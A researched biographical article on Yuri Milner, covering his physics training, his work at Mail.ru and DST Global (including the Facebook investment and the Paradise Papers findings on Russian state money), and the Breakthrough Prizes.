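# Yuri Milner's career: physics, internet investing and the Breakthrough Prizes

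## How did a Moscow physicist come to lead Russia's largest internet company?

Yuri Milner (born in Moscow in 1961) is a technology investor who also funds science prizes and the search for life beyond Earth. He trained as a theoretical physicist, gave up research in 1989, studied business in the United States and worked in banking before he turned to the internet in 1999. He ran Mail.ru, a Russian email service and web portal, from 2001 to 2003, and in 2005 he co-founded the holding company that later took the Mail.ru name. The purchase of a small stake in Facebook in 2009 made him known outside Russia. In 2012 he co-founded the Breakthrough Prizes, $3 million awards for scientists, and in 2015 he launched the Breakthrough Initiatives, a set of space science programmes.

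The short official biography on the prize website, Breakthrough Prize's *Yuri Milner*, follows the same outline. Documents from the time confirm most of it, but they give a different date for the founding of his company. They also cover the years between business school and 1999, which the biography omits.

### The company names

Much of the confusion about Milner's business career comes from four overlapping names.

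| Name | What it was | Milner's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail.ru | The email service and portal, and the business that ran them | Chief executive, 2001–2003 |
| Digital Sky Technologies (DST) | A holding company, launched in 2005, that bought into Russian-language internet businesses, Mail.ru among them | Co-founder |
| Mail.ru Group | The new name of Digital Sky Technologies from September 2010; it listed in London that November and later became VK | Chairman until March 2012 |
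| DST Global | A separate investment firm, set up in 2009 for deals outside Russia | Founder and chief executive |

Hempel (2010), in *Facebook's friend in Russia*, a profile for Fortune magazine, reported that Milner renamed the Russian holding company Mail.ru Group ahead of its flotation and let the international firm keep the initials DST. The two firms remained linked for a while. Mail.ru Group's *Offering of 32,925,783 Ordinary Shares in the form of Global Depositary Receipts* (2010), the prospectus for the flotation, describes an agreement letting DST Global use Mail.ru Group's offices free of charge. If DST Global sold certain of its shares in Facebook or in the games company Zynga, Mail.ru Group had the right to sell some of its own to the same buyer on the same terms. The firms also shared two directors. "DST's stake" in an article from 2010 can therefore mean either firm's holding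 or both together. Hempel put Milner's share of Facebook at roughly 10%, while Mail.ru Group declared 2.38%.

### Physics

Milner earned what the prospectus calls an advanced degree in theoretical physics at Moscow State University in 1985. He then did research until 1989 at the Lebedev Physical Institute, the Academy of Sciences' physics institute in Moscow. His official biography gives his field as quantum field theory, the mathematical framework that treats particles as excitations of underlying fields. Hempel says he studied particle physics, which is much the same thing, since particle physicists use that framework for their calculations.

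According to later accounts, Vitaly Ginzburg, who won a Nobel Prize in 2003, supervised Milner during these years, and Milner was friends with Andrei Sakharov, the nuclear physicist and human rights campaigner. Both claims are plausible, though Sakharov returned to Moscow from internal exile only at the end of 1986 and died in December 1989, so he and Milner could have overlapped at the institute for three years at most. The biographies in the prospectus and on the prize website mention neither man and list no thesis or papers.

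According to the South China Morning Post, Milner decided that he would never rise to the top of physics, dropped out of his doctoral programme and started selling computers.

### Wharton

Later profiles often mention the computers, which some describe as grey-market machines, but an account from the time describes different work. The Daily Pennsylvanian, the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, interviewed Milner in November 1990, during his first term at Wharton, the university's business school. He said he had been a manager at a small "independent" company in Moscow (he hesitated to call it private) that organised business forums and conferences for Russians and Americans. The company later opened a business night school under the auspices of Moscow State University and hired two American professors, one to teach business and one to teach English. Milner said he had been "a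 different man" until a year and a half earlier. That would be the spring of 1989, which fits the date the prospectus gives for the end of his research.

The interview is the better evidence for the forums and the night school, since Milner gave it within months of leaving that job. It is weak evidence against the computer business, because the article also omits his four years of research, going straight from the degree to the company, and he could easily have done both kinds of business in Moscow in 1989.

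Milner came to Wharton through a family acquaintance, Aron Katsenelinboigen, a professor of decision sciences there who had lived in the United States since 1973 and had known Milner since he was a baby. Milner wrote to him after deciding to learn business from Americans. Soviet permission to study abroad used to take an "infinity", Milner said, but officials handled his case with "fantastic speed", which he attributed to perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme. John Enyart, who ran graduate admissions, called him the first Soviet citizen at Wharton who was not an émigré. Thirty years later, Milner told the Israeli business newspaper Globes that the school had waived its usual entrance tests because nobody could sit them in the Soviet Union (*Yuri Milner to fund Wharton degrees for 60 Israeli students*).

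Milner's accounts of the teaching changed over time. In 1990 he told the student paper that the concepts were "very simple" and that the subject was "broader than physics but less deep". In 2020 he recalled arriving without knowing the terminology, including what people meant by stocks and bonds.

Milner enrolled in 1990, before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and he left with his government's consent and a plan to return. Several profiles mistakenly tie his departure to the Soviet collapse. The South China Morning Post places it in the late 1980s, "as the Soviet Union collapsed", and Hempel described him as the first "post-Soviet" Russian to enrol. Milner wanted to be "like a bridge" between Soviet and Western markets. Katsenelinboigen was less sure this would last, telling the paper that Stalin too had sent many people to the West before the terror.

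Milner attended Wharton's MBA programme in the early 1990s but, by his own account, did not complete the degree. He told Globes that when the dean invited him to address the class of 2017, he mentioned this and asked whether anyone had checked his file. The dean replied that they had checked and still wanted him. The prospectus, for whose accuracy the company took formal responsibility, says only that he "attended" from 1990 to 1992. The university's own pages are less clear. Wharton School's *Wharton Graduation 2017 Speakers Announced* calls him an "MBA alumnus" who "attended" in the early 1990s. University of Pennsylvania's *A Firm Commitment*, about a $10 million gift from Milner and his wife for Israeli students, lists him as "WG'92", the style the university uses for a 1992 graduate. An early 2011 profile in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, called him the programme's first Russian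 graduate.

### The World Bank and Menatep

After Wharton, he worked at the World Bank in Washington on the development of Russia's financial sector. He then returned to Moscow to join Menatep, the bank of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, one of the businessmen who grew very rich in the privatisations of the 1990s. He became head of its brokerage, Alliance-Menatep, in 1995 and deputy chairman of the bank, in charge of its investment division, in 1997. He left in early 1998.

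Hempel credits him with building Menatep's brokerage and investment-banking divisions and structuring Russia's first tender offer, a takeover bid for the Moscow confectioner Red October. A tender offer is a public offer to buy shareholders' shares at a stated price, so a bidder can bypass the company's managers. Milner told her that Harvard had interviewed him and written a business case about the bid.

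Milner's official biography skips from Wharton to the internet, omitting his work at the World Bank and Menatep. The prospectus mentions the World Bank but describes his time at Menatep only as "a number of management positions in Russia". Khodorkovsky was in prison when the company published it. Whatever the reason, both accounts leave out the most relevant part of Milner's training. By 1999 he had spent several years valuing Russian companies and bidding for them, and he later did mostly the same kind of work with websites.

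### NetBridge and the merger with Port.ru

Milner decided to move into the internet business after reading a Morgan Stanley report in 1999 on the rise of the European internet, to which the bank's star analyst Mary Meeker had contributed. According to Hempel, he concluded that Russian equivalents of eBay and Yahoo were bound to appear and that it was time to build them. He took the idea to his friend Gregory Finger, who ran the Moscow office of New Century Holdings, a New York investment firm. New Century agreed to invest $4.5 million if Milner and Finger each added $750,000 of their own, for a total of $6 million. The National's profile gives Milner's starting sum as $700,000, which is close enough to his personal share to suggest that the newspaper mistook that share for the total.

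The new company, NetBridge, copied American sites one by one. Molotok.ru was an auction site modeled on eBay, Boom.ru offered free web hosting like GeoCities, 24x7 was an online shop modeled on Amazon, and List.ru was a portal. Then the dot-com crash came, and according to The National, none of the copies was a success a year after the launch. Molotok may have been a partial exception, since it still had enough value in December 2008 for Port.ru, the company that operated the Mail.ru portal, to promise Molotok's owner by contract that it would not run a competing marketplace.

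In February 2001 NetBridge merged with Port.ru, the owner of Mail.ru, and the combined company took the email service's name. The National dates the merger to 2002, but Mail.ru Group's *Annual report 2011* gives the earlier date, which is consistent with the prospectus listing Milner as chief executive from 2001. Hempel describes Mail.ru as one of Milner's portfolio companies, in need of rescue. There may be some truth in this, since the prospectus says Finger made an early investment in Mail.ru on behalf of New Century. If that investment came before the merger, NetBridge and Port.ru already had an investor in common.

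Milner began by dismissing 70% of the staff, according to Hempel, or 80%, according to The National. Neither gives a headcount. The email service had users but almost no income. Milner later joked at a conference that it was free and lived on advertising, but there was no advertising, "so it was just free". The National reports that the company broke even within two years, which would be about 2003, the year he stepped down as chief executive. Hempel writes that he handed the company to a 23-year-old engineer, whom she does not name. The description fits Dmitry Grishin, later chief executive of Mail.ru Group.

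### Did he found Mail.ru Group in 1999?

The chronology in the 2011 annual report leaves little room for the claim, made in Milner's official biography and in *Internet Technology*, a page on his website, that he founded Mail.ru. The webmail service went live in 1998, before Milner had put any money into the internet. The business called Mail.ru dates from the merger of February 2001. The company that became Mail.ru Group began in 2005 as Digital Sky Technologies and was renamed only in September 2010. Milner's entry in the prospectus states that he "founded the Company in 2005".

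Milner founded NetBridge, one of the two companies that formed the merged business, in 1999. That date is defensible for Mail.ru Group if the name loosely covers everything that became part of the later company. The same reasoning allows an even earlier date, and Mail.ru Group's *Appointment of new Chairman* (2012), a stock exchange notice, gives 1998. The prize website also says Milner founded DST Global after he "took the firm public in 2010", but DST Global had been running since 2009.

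### Digital Sky Technologies

In 2005, New Century moved away from Russian internet projects, and Finger left the firm and launched Digital Sky Technologies with Milner. The prospectus also lists Mikhail Vinchel as a founder. Goldman Sachs and the American hedge fund Tiger Global were among the first outside investors, and the metals magnate Alisher Usmanov bought in later.

In its early years, Digital Sky Technologies held stakes in other companies without controlling them. It took a minority stake in the social network Odnoklassniki in 2007 and also owned part of Mail.ru. Because it did not yet control Mail.ru, it could not count that company's 2008 revenue of $111.5 million as its own, and it reported revenue of only $0.1 million. In 2009 it took control of Mail.ru and the recruitment site HeadHunter, and its reported revenue rose to $148.3 million. The following year it bought the instant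 messaging service ICQ and raised its ownership of both Mail.ru and Odnoklassniki to 100%. It also held 24.99% of VKontakte, the largest Russian social network.

Edward Shenderovich, another internet investor, gave The National an account that matches these figures. He said the companies "were already there and were slowly growing", and that Milner was instrumental in bringing them together. Hempel wrote that by October 2010, businesses the company controlled served 75% of the pages on the Russian-speaking web. In its prospectus, the company called itself the largest internet company in the Russian-speaking world, but only "one of the largest" in Russia itself.

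### The flotation of November 2010

Mail.ru Group sold its shares in London as global depositary receipts, priced at $27.70 each. A bank holds the actual shares and issues receipts against them, in this case one per share, and investors can trade the receipts on a foreign exchange.

| Seller | Receipts | Value at $27.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail.ru Group (new shares) | 3,032,727 | $84 million |
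| Existing shareholders | 29,893,056 | $828 million |
| Total | 32,925,783 | $912 million |

Press reports that the company "raised $912 million" are misleading, because the sale was mainly a way for early backers to take money out. About 90% of the proceeds went to existing shareholders. The company received $84 million, which it planned to put toward buying another 7.5% of VKontakte.

Demand was strong all the same. According to The Moscow Times' *Mail.ru Up 30% After $912M Sale* (2010), the price was at the top of the advertised range, and two people familiar with the deal said investors had ordered twenty times the shares on offer. The receipts closed their first day up 30%, at $36. A London fund manager told the paper that investors were attracted by a good business and "the Facebook factor". The offer price valued the company at about $5.4 billion.

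The buyers got very little say in the company because it had two classes of shares. The ordinary shares behind the receipts carried one vote each, and the Class A shares that the main owners kept carried 25. The receipts on sale represented about 17% of the company and roughly 1% of the votes. Usmanov's companies, the South African media group Naspers, and the founders kept close to 98% of the votes between them.

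Milner owned less of the company than his prominence would suggest. Before the sale he had 7.46 million shares, just under 4% of the total and a little over half as many as Finger or Vinchel. He offered up to 4.07 million of them, worth about $113 million before costs, although part of that belonged to Grishin, who had a minority stake in one of Milner's holding vehicles. Afterwards Milner would have 1.7% of the shares and 2.9% of the votes. However, the three founders had agreed to vote as a block, with 17.4% of the votes between them, and Finger and Vinchel had agreed to share with him, in certain circumstances, the proceeds of selling their own shares. He also had a share in the fees and profits of a fund controlled by Usmanov, which held another 14.5% of the company.

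### Departure

Milner stayed on as non-executive chairman while Grishin ran the company. Revenue rose 59% in 2011, to $515 million, and the company's stake in VKontakte reached 39.99%. On 14 March 2012 the company announced that Milner was leaving the board and that Grishin would become chairman and remain chief executive. In his statement, Milner gave no reason for leaving and described Grishin as someone "whom I brought in as a co-founder". Grishin wished him continued success at DST Global.

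## How did DST Global invest, and where did its money come from?

DST Global became famous for investing in Facebook, but Digital Sky Technologies, the future Mail.ru Group, made the first purchase, buying 1.96% of Facebook in May 2009. Milner set up DST Global that year, and its funds bought most of the Facebook shares that the two companies acquired later.

### The Facebook deal

In January 2009 Milner called Gideon Yu, then Facebook's chief financial officer. Yu often took calls from billionaires who wanted a stake in the company and, according to Hempel, he nearly hung up. He told Milner not to travel just to see him, but Milner flew to California anyway. The next morning Milner and his partner Alexander Tamas, a former Goldman Sachs banker, met Yu in a Palo Alto Starbucks. Yu was impressed enough to take Milner to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, who had once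 consulted Milner about a Russian social network.

Facebook (2009) announced the deal on 26 May. Digital Sky Technologies paid $200 million for preferred shares amounting to 1.96% of the company, which implies a value for the whole of:

$200 million ÷ 0.0196 ≈ $10.2 billion

Facebook gave its valuation as $10 billion. The $10.2 billion figure probably includes the $0.2 billion investment.

The price was high by some comparisons but not others. Microsoft had invested at a $15 billion valuation in late 2007, but Zuckerberg pointed out that its investment was part of a wider partnership, made when the market was at its peak. By 2009, according to The Moscow Times' *DST Pays $200M for 2% of Facebook*, Facebook had struggled to finance its expansion because of the economic crisis. Fortune's *Yuri Milner adds $1.7 billion to his VC warchest* (2015) put Milner's price at least 20% above anyone else's.

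The second part of the deal followed in July, when Digital Sky Technologies offered to buy up to $100 million of common shares from current and former employees. Hempel (2009), in *How Facebook employees can cash out*, reported a price of $14.77 a share, which valued Facebook at only $6.5 billion. Common shares lack the protections of preferred ones, such as the right to be repaid first if the company fails, so they sell for less. If employees took up the whole offer, Digital Sky Technologies would have paid a total of $300 million for 3.5% of Facebook, at an average valuation of about $8.6 billion, below the headline figure of $10 billion.

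### Giving up control

Milner took no board seat at Facebook and no right to send an observer to board meetings. People in Silicon Valley soon called such terms "DST-style", but Facebook said in its announcement that they were its usual practice with recent investors.

By the time Facebook prepared to go public in 2012, Zuckerberg had the right to vote nearly all the Facebook shares held by DST Global and Mail.ru Group on most questions. The two firms had also agreed not to nominate directors, buy Facebook's assets or form a group with other shareholders. Interfax's *DST to raise stake in Facebook with purchase of shares from cofounder* (2012) gives their combined share of the votes as 7.8%, which Zuckerberg could add to his own 28.2%.

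Alisher Usmanov, Milner's largest backer, later said the idea was his. In The Moscow Times' *Russia's Richest Man Is Out to Prove a Point* (2012), Usmanov recalled that Milner doubted he could buy such a stake. Usmanov said he told Milner to ask Zuckerberg for far more shares, without voting rights. Hempel's profile presents the approach as Milner's. Usmanov's account could still be true of the larger purchases after May 2009.

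Facebook raised cash at a good price during a bad year, without Zuckerberg giving up any control. Employees could sell some of their shares before the company went public. Milner got a stake in a company that other investors also wanted to buy into, and he could increase that stake at a lower price by buying employees' shares.

In return, he took on the risk that Facebook would stay private for years. He could not force it to go public or replace its managers, and he could not tell his own investors when they would get their money back. Hempel writes that he also generally did without preferred shares because he thought his bets were too large for such protection to help much. The shares he bought from employees were not preferred, but the first $200 million bought preferred stock.

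### Why Milner thought it would work

Milner had a theory, which he called "Zuckerberg's Law", that the amount of information people share on the web doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, it would grow between 10 and 32 times in five years. He expected people to rely increasingly on friends' recommendations, and therefore on social networks, to decide what to buy or where to travel. He thought a few companies would benefit enormously, and he wanted a stake in most of them.

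He also had experience that American investors lacked. Russia's online advertising market was small, so his companies there had learned to make money from subscriptions, small payments and virtual gifts. The social network VKontakte had sold credits to its users for years, and had let game developers give credits to people who downloaded their games until users began opening fake accounts to collect more. Zuckerberg, who met with Milner about once a month, drew on his advice when Facebook launched its own virtual currency, Facebook Credits, and the company took steps to limit that kind of abuse.

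Staying off boards left Milner free to back competitors, since a director who sees one company's plans cannot easily invest in its rival. He told Hempel he was trying to "mimic the public investment pattern", meaning he wanted to buy into rival companies as freely as a stock market investor can. When he explained his policy of staying off boards at a San Francisco conference in November 2010, he was also chairman of Russia's Mail.ru Group, which owned social networks that competed with Facebook. He called Mail.ru the exception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook’s Russian investor Yuri Milner talks strategy, not Twitter*.

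Milner could also move quickly because his firm had no formal investment committee and, in practice, he made the decisions himself. About 70% of his staff came from Goldman Sachs, and he joked that he was taking the bank's people because it hadn't given him a job 10 years earlier.

### The later deals

Milner kept buying Facebook shares. By October 2010 his companies had spent just over $800 million on roughly 10% of the company, and in 2011 they bought more alongside Goldman Sachs. When Facebook went public in May 2012, DST Global took in $1.74 billion by selling 45.66 million shares, and Mail.ru Group received $745 million for another 19.6 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Usmanov Shows His Acumen Again in Facebook IPO* (2012).

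Adjusted for a share split in 2010, the preferred shares had cost $4.54 each and the employees' shares about $2.95. At the flotation price of $38, the preferred shares were worth about eight times what they had cost, and the employees' shares almost thirteen times. DST Global earned those returns only on the shares it sold that day. It kept about 65% of its holding, which an agreement allowed it to sell in stages over 18 months, and by October Facebook was trading at around half the flotation price. DST Global sold the rest in 2012 and 2013.

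Other deals followed the same pattern of large sums for small stakes in companies that were already growing fast.

| Company | Year | Investment | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zynga (online games) | 2009 | Part of a $180 million round | Listed in 2011; lost over three-quarters of its flotation price within about a year |
| Groupon (discount deals) | 2010 | $135 million, with Battery Ventures | Listed in 2011; lost over three-quarters of its flotation price within about a year |
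| Alibaba (Chinese online retail) | 2011 | $1.6 billion from a group led by DST Global, for under 5% | Estimated return of 500–600% when it sold part in 2015; sold the rest in 2016 |
| Twitter | 2011 | Roughly $400 million, judging by the documents discussed below | Sold by May 2014 |
| SpaceX (rockets) | 2013 | About $10 million from Milner | Sold two years later for $23.56 million |

Groupon was 17 months old when Milner flew to Chicago in April 2010 and proposed terms on the spot. The investment valued the company at $1.35 billion. Groupon and Zynga both later fell in value, but Milner did not necessarily lose money because he had invested well before they went public. His return on each depends on when he sold.

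The Russian company kept some of these early holdings. When Mail.ru Group listed in London, it had 2.4% of Facebook, 5.1% of Groupon and 1.5% of Zynga. The Moscow Times' *Mail.ru Seeks $876 Million in IPO* (2010) reported that Goldman Sachs analysts estimated the three stakes were worth $900 million, against $340 million in the company's accounts. Goldman was helping to sell the shares and owned 1% of the company, so it stood to gain from a high estimate.

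*DST plans to raise giant venture capital fund* (Primack, 2010) mentioned reports that Milner had just lost out on a Twitter funding round. Milner invested in the company the following year.

*What the “Paradise Papers” missed* (Henni, 2017) is the source of the Alibaba figures and lists $40 million for the home-rental site Airbnb and a share of a $100 million round for the music service Spotify. DST Global was also an early investor in JD.com, another Chinese online retailer.

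Milner more than doubled his money on SpaceX in two years, but he told the South China Morning Post that he had underestimated the market for satellites and that selling early "was a mistake".

### Usmanov

Usmanov bought roughly a third of Digital Sky Technologies in September 2008. By October 2010 new investors had diluted his stake to 25%, and he controlled two of the eight board seats. He had spent six years in prison in Soviet Uzbekistan in the 1980s for fraud and embezzlement. Uzbekistan's supreme court cleared him in 2000, and he has always said the charges were false.

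Hempel asked Milner whether his own checks on Usmanov had found anything. "I cannot give you the details of that," he replied. He pointed out that Goldman Sachs, Tiger Global and Naspers had all examined his company before investing. Zynga and Groupon did little checking of their own because Facebook had already accepted his money. The Benton Institute's *Kremlin Cash Behind Billionaire’s Twitter and Facebook Investments* reports that when someone at a San Francisco conference in autumn 2010 asked Milner who his investors were, he did not answer and kept turning to the moderator as if he had not understood.

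Milner's firm has since described Usmanov as one of 50 passive investors in the funds that bought Facebook shares, which understates his importance. The Moscow Times' source valued his interest in Facebook at about $3 billion just before trading began, more than 40% of the roughly $7 billion held by DST Global and Mail.ru Group together. He had no votes at Facebook, though, and said that he had no direct control over Milner's company and gave advice when asked.

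### The Paradise Papers

In November 2017, news organisations coordinated by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published findings from the Paradise Papers, a leak of confidential records about offshore companies. The ICIJ set out the evidence on Milner, which concerned two Russian state-controlled companies, in *Kremlin-owned Firms Linked to Major Investments in Twitter and Facebook*.

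The first was VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. In July 2011 VTB put at least $191 million into DST Investments 3, an Isle of Man company, and received the vast majority of its shares. Milner used that company to pay for nearly half of DST Global's stake in Twitter. Several months after Twitter went public in late 2013, VTB transferred most of its shares in DST Investments 3 to a company called Kanton Services.

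Milner confirmed that VTB had helped fund the investments in Twitter and JD.com. He said the bank was a limited partner with no control over Twitter or DST Global's vehicles, and that he had thought of it at the time as just another investor. VTB said it had made a profit and had never done a politically motivated deal. Sergey Aleksashenko, who sat on its board in the 1990s, disagreed: "Whatever the Kremlin wants, VTB is ready to do."

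The second was Gazprom Investholding, a subsidiary of the state gas company. Usmanov ran the subsidiary for more than a decade. It lent money to Kanton Services, which held shares in a DST Global vehicle that invested in Facebook. ICIJ's *Senators Urge Adding Usmanov To Official Oligarch List, Citing Paradise Papers Revelations* reported that the vehicle held about $1 billion of Facebook shares shortly before the company went public in 2012. Kanton had several links to Usmanov, and one of his business associates owned all its shares in 2009.

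Milner confirmed that Kanton was an investor but said he had not known of any link to Gazprom until the reporters contacted him in September 2017. He also said Kanton could have paid for its Facebook investment with money from other sources. Gazprom Investholding said the loans were for "general corporate purposes", and Usmanov's spokesman said that none of the money Usmanov put into Facebook was borrowed from state institutions.

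The evidence is much stronger for Twitter than for Facebook. Company records show VTB's payment for the Twitter deal, and both the bank and Milner confirmed VTB's part in it. For Facebook, the documents establish that Gazprom Investholding lent to Kanton and that Kanton invested, but they do not show that Kanton used the borrowed money to buy the shares. According to a fact sheet on Milner's website, a 2018 report by the accounting firm KPMG showed the Gazprom claim to be untrue. Gazprom commissioned that report, so it carries less weight than an independent inquiry would.

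The reporters found "no indication" that the Kremlin had gained influence over either company or received inside information. Henni argued that a political plan was unlikely because DST Global sold its shares just as the Russian government was learning how much social networks mattered, a strange time to give up a foothold. His argument is about motive and cannot settle where the money came from, but it fits the voting terms, which gave Zuckerberg the investor's votes and left it little influence to pass on.

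The same investigation reported that Milner had put $850,000 into Cadre, a property technology company co-founded by Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law. Milner said the money was his own and that he had met Kushner once.

### Under 5% or under 3%?

In 2017 Milner's spokesman said VTB had supplied less than 5% of DST Global's capital and that no other Russian government institution had invested, according to Gulf News' *Early backer of Facebook linked to Russia bank, Kushner platform*. The later fact sheet puts VTB's share at less than 3%.

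Both figures can be correct, because each compares VTB's money with everything DST Global had raised at the time, and VTB's share shrank as the total grew. The firm had invested about $7 billion by 2017 and then raised several more funds without Russian money, including one of almost $4 billion in 2021.

VTB probably paid for around two-fifths of the Twitter stake, but neither percentage is specific to that deal. Both also exclude money from Usmanov, a private investor, and any state money that reached the funds through Kanton.

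The fact sheet also says all of VTB's capital arrived before 2011, but the Isle of Man records show the $191 million arriving in July 2011. The fact sheet itself lists VTB among the investors in the vehicle that bought into Twitter that year.

### Ties to the Russian state

While he was making these deals, Milner sat on President Dmitry Medvedev's commission on modernisation, which ran from 2009 to 2012 and promoted new technology, including wider access to broadband. In February 2010 he hosted a dinner in Russia for American internet executives on a State Department trip, and that summer he attended a dinner for Medvedev in San Francisco. Relations between the two governments were fairly good then, and the American side was encouraging such contacts. His fact sheet says he has never met Vladimir Putin, alone or in a group, but does not mention the commission.

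Milner says he has had no business interests in Russia since 2012 and has not visited since 2014. DST Global says it has raised no Russian money since its second fund, in 2011. *A Russian tech billionaire says he gave up his citizenship* (Gordon, 2022) cites a letter in which DST Global said it had exited both Facebook and Twitter before 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea, but the fact sheet dates the final Twitter sale to May 2014, two months after the annexation.

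In January 2018 the US Treasury included Milner on a list of Russian "oligarchs" that Congress had required under a 2017 sanctions law. The Treasury named nearly a hundred Russians worth at least $1 billion. Being on the list carried no sanctions or other penalty and was not a finding of wrongdoing.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, DST Global condemned "Russia's war against Ukraine, its sovereign neighbour". The Breakthrough Prize Foundation, Milner's science charity, denounced "unprovoked and brutal assaults" on civilians. Milner and his organisations pledged $14.5 million for humanitarian aid. Milner himself called the war a "heartbreaking tragedy" and said he stood fully behind both statements, but declined to give an opinion of Putin. That October he announced that he and his family had given up their Russian citizenship over the summer. He had been an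 Israeli citizen since 1999.

The United States, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Usmanov over the war, and VTB was already under American sanctions. Gordon and the South China Morning Post both wrote about this subject, and neither reports any sanctions against Milner. His business since then also suggests there were none. Fusion Energy Base's *DST Global Partners* lists the firm among the backers of Proxima Fusion, a German company, in July 2026, and European or American sanctions would have made such deals very difficult.

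### The firm in 2025 and 2026

DST Global started with a few social media investments and grew into a large investor in many kinds of technology. By 2022 it had more than 150 investors, had backed over 80 companies, and had offices in Silicon Valley, New York, London and Hong Kong. In 2018 Milner raised the firm's share of profits from 20% to 25%, and some investors left as a result.

DST Global's current size is hard to establish. Some listings still give $7 billion, the total it had invested by 2017, and others give $50 billion under management without giving a source. Lessin once described the firm as "essentially a one-man show" in *How Outsider Yuri Milner Built an Inside Track*. The firm now credits four co-founders besides Milner: Saurabh Gupta, John Lindfors, Rahul Mehta and Tom Stafford.

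Many of DST Global's recent investments are in artificial intelligence. In a 2026 announcement from Intel Capital, the chipmaker's investment arm, Milner said he looked forward to supporting Higgsfield, which makes AI tools for producing video. NeuronFeed's database entry *DST Global* lists 28 investments in 2025 and includes the AI developers Anthropic, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI among the firm's holdings, with the Anthropic deal dated May 2026. A database is weaker evidence than an announcement by the companies. The $82.1 billion it shows for four deals is the total raised from all investors in those funding rounds, and DST Global's own share would be far smaller.

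## What are the Breakthrough Prizes, and how are they awarded?

The Breakthrough Prizes are annual awards of $3 million each in fundamental physics, the life sciences and mathematics. The first prizes were for physics only. On 31 July 2012, about ten weeks after Facebook went public, Milner announced nine winners he had picked himself. He paid $3 million into each winner's bank account that week, according to the Kyiv Post.

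### The first nine laureates

Breakthrough Prize's launch announcement, *New annual US$3 million Fundamental Physics Prize recognizes transformative advances* (2012), named nine winners, all of whom did theoretical work. Edward Witten, Ashoke Sen, Juan Maldacena and Nathan Seiberg worked on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and on related quantum field theories. Alan Guth and Andrei Linde developed cosmic inflation, the idea that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first moments. Nima Arkani-Hamed proposed extra dimensions of space and other new physics, Alexei Kitaev devised a way to protect a quantum computer's memory from errors, and Maxim Kontsevich developed mathematics that string theorists use.

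The Nobel Prize in Physics was worth about $1.2 million that year, and up to three people could share it. Milner gave each of his nine winners the full $3 million. Times Higher Education noted that his prize also had no limit on how many people could share it.

The Breakthrough and Nobel prizes differ most in the proof they require. Nobel committees generally wait until experiments or observations have confirmed a theory. Milner was willing to reward an idea that, in his words, "expands our understanding of at least what is possible", according to Physics Today's *New, multimillion-dollar prizes reward theoretical physicists* (2012).

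Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and longtime critic of string theory, objected at once. In a Nature report that Scientific American ran as *9 Theoretical Physicists Win Massive New Cash Award*, he said people were getting $3 million for work that was "untestable or has just been shown to be wrong". He meant that string theory was untestable and that supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle, and extra dimensions had been shown to be wrong. New results from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, had weakened the case for both. Milner replied that the collider had not yet shown its full potential and suggested returning to the question in a few years. The collider had still found no supersymmetric particles when its four main experiments won the prize in 2025. Woit's complaint applies much less to inflation, which fits many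 observations of the early universe, or to Kitaev's work.

### Life sciences, mathematics and younger scientists

Milner paid for the physics prize alone but found partners for the next one, saying that human disease called for "a much bigger effort". The February 2013 announcement, Breakthrough Prize's *Art Levinson, Sergey Brin and Anne Wojcicki, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan*, names the partners in its title. Brin co-founded Google, and Wojcicki co-founded the genetic testing company 23andMe. Levinson, then chairman of Apple, chaired the new foundation, and the two couples and Milner put up the money. All six chose the first 11 winners, according to Popular Science's *Silicon Valley Tycoons Bestow Surprise $33 Million Prize*. One winner, the neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann, thought the news was a practical joke or a scam.

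Milner and Zuckerberg announced the mathematics prize that December. They planned to choose the first winners with the help of experts, according to Physics Today's *Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics announced* (2013). They picked Simon Donaldson, Jacob Lurie, Terence Tao, Richard Taylor and Kontsevich, for whom it was a second $3 million prize. Lurie and Tao had both assumed that Milner wanted to meet them to get advice on candidates.

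The foundation also makes smaller awards to people near the start of their careers:

| Award | Amount | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Horizons Prizes | $100,000 | Early-career physicists and mathematicians |
| Maryam Mirzakhani New Frontiers Prize | $50,000 | Women who finished a mathematics PhD in the past two years |
| Vera Rubin New Frontiers Prize (new in 2026) | $50,000 | Women who finished a physics PhD in the past two years |

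The Breakthrough Junior Challenge is a video competition in which students explain a scientific idea. Breakthrough Prize (2026) announced that Matea Cañizares, an 18-year-old from Quito, had won the eleventh contest with a video on quark-gluon plasma, a very hot form of matter. She and her teacher received $400,000 in educational awards, including a $250,000 college scholarship for Cañizares.

### Who pays

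The list of backers has changed several times. Breakthrough Prize (2014) listed Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and his wife Cathy Zhang among the founders. The call for the 2019 prizes, which SpaceNews carried, no longer included them but listed Pony Ma of the Chinese internet company Tencent as a sponsor. By April 2026, he was no longer listed either. Breakthrough Prize (2026) named the founders as Brin, Chan and Zuckerberg, the Milners, and Wojcicki, and listed foundations they established as the prizes' sponsors. The announcement does not specify how they divide the cost.

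The life sciences foundation received $12.6 million in contributions in the year to May 2025, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax filings, *Breakthrough Prize In Life Sciences Foundation*. Milner is its president and Zuckerberg and Wojcicki are directors, all unpaid. The foundation ended that year owing $1.1 million more than it owned, so it has no endowment and needs new donations every year. The Nobel Foundation, by contrast, gets most of its money from investment returns on Alfred Nobel's fortune.

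Contributions were once much larger. The life sciences foundation took in $28 million in the year to May 2015, when it offered up to six prizes a year, compared with three now.

### From nomination to decision

Nominations for the 2027 prizes ran from 22 April to 17 July 2026. Under Breakthrough Prize's *Rules*, anyone can nominate a candidate online, but no one can nominate themselves. The nominator supplies basic biographical details, references to the candidate's publications and at least one letter of recommendation from a third party.

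The prizes differ in how recent the work must be. The life sciences *Rules* exclude publications more than 15 years old. The mathematics *Rules* emphasise work from the past ten years but allow earlier work, and physics has no cut-off.

Past laureates then choose the winners, though the founders picked the first laureates in all three fields. Breakthrough Prize (2026) lists 33 committee members in physics, 81 in life sciences and 15 in mathematics for the 2027 prizes. The published rules do not explain how members vote, draw up a shortlist or deal with conflicts of interest.

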